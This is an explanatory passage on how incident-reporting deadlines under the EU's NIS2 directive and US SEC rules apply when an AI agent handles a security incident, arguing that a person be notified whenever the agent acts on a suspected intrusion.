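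Reporting duties apply whether a person or an agent handles the incident. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in covered sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must cover the likely root cause and the measures taken, and a good audit record would supply much of this information. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 give listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after deciding it is material.

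If an agent contains an intrusion at 3 a.m. and closes the case, it is unclear when the organisation became aware of the intrusion. The organisation would be unwise to assume that the 24 hours begin only when someone reads the log the next morning. The system should notify a person whenever it acts on a suspected intrusion, even if the action needed no approval.
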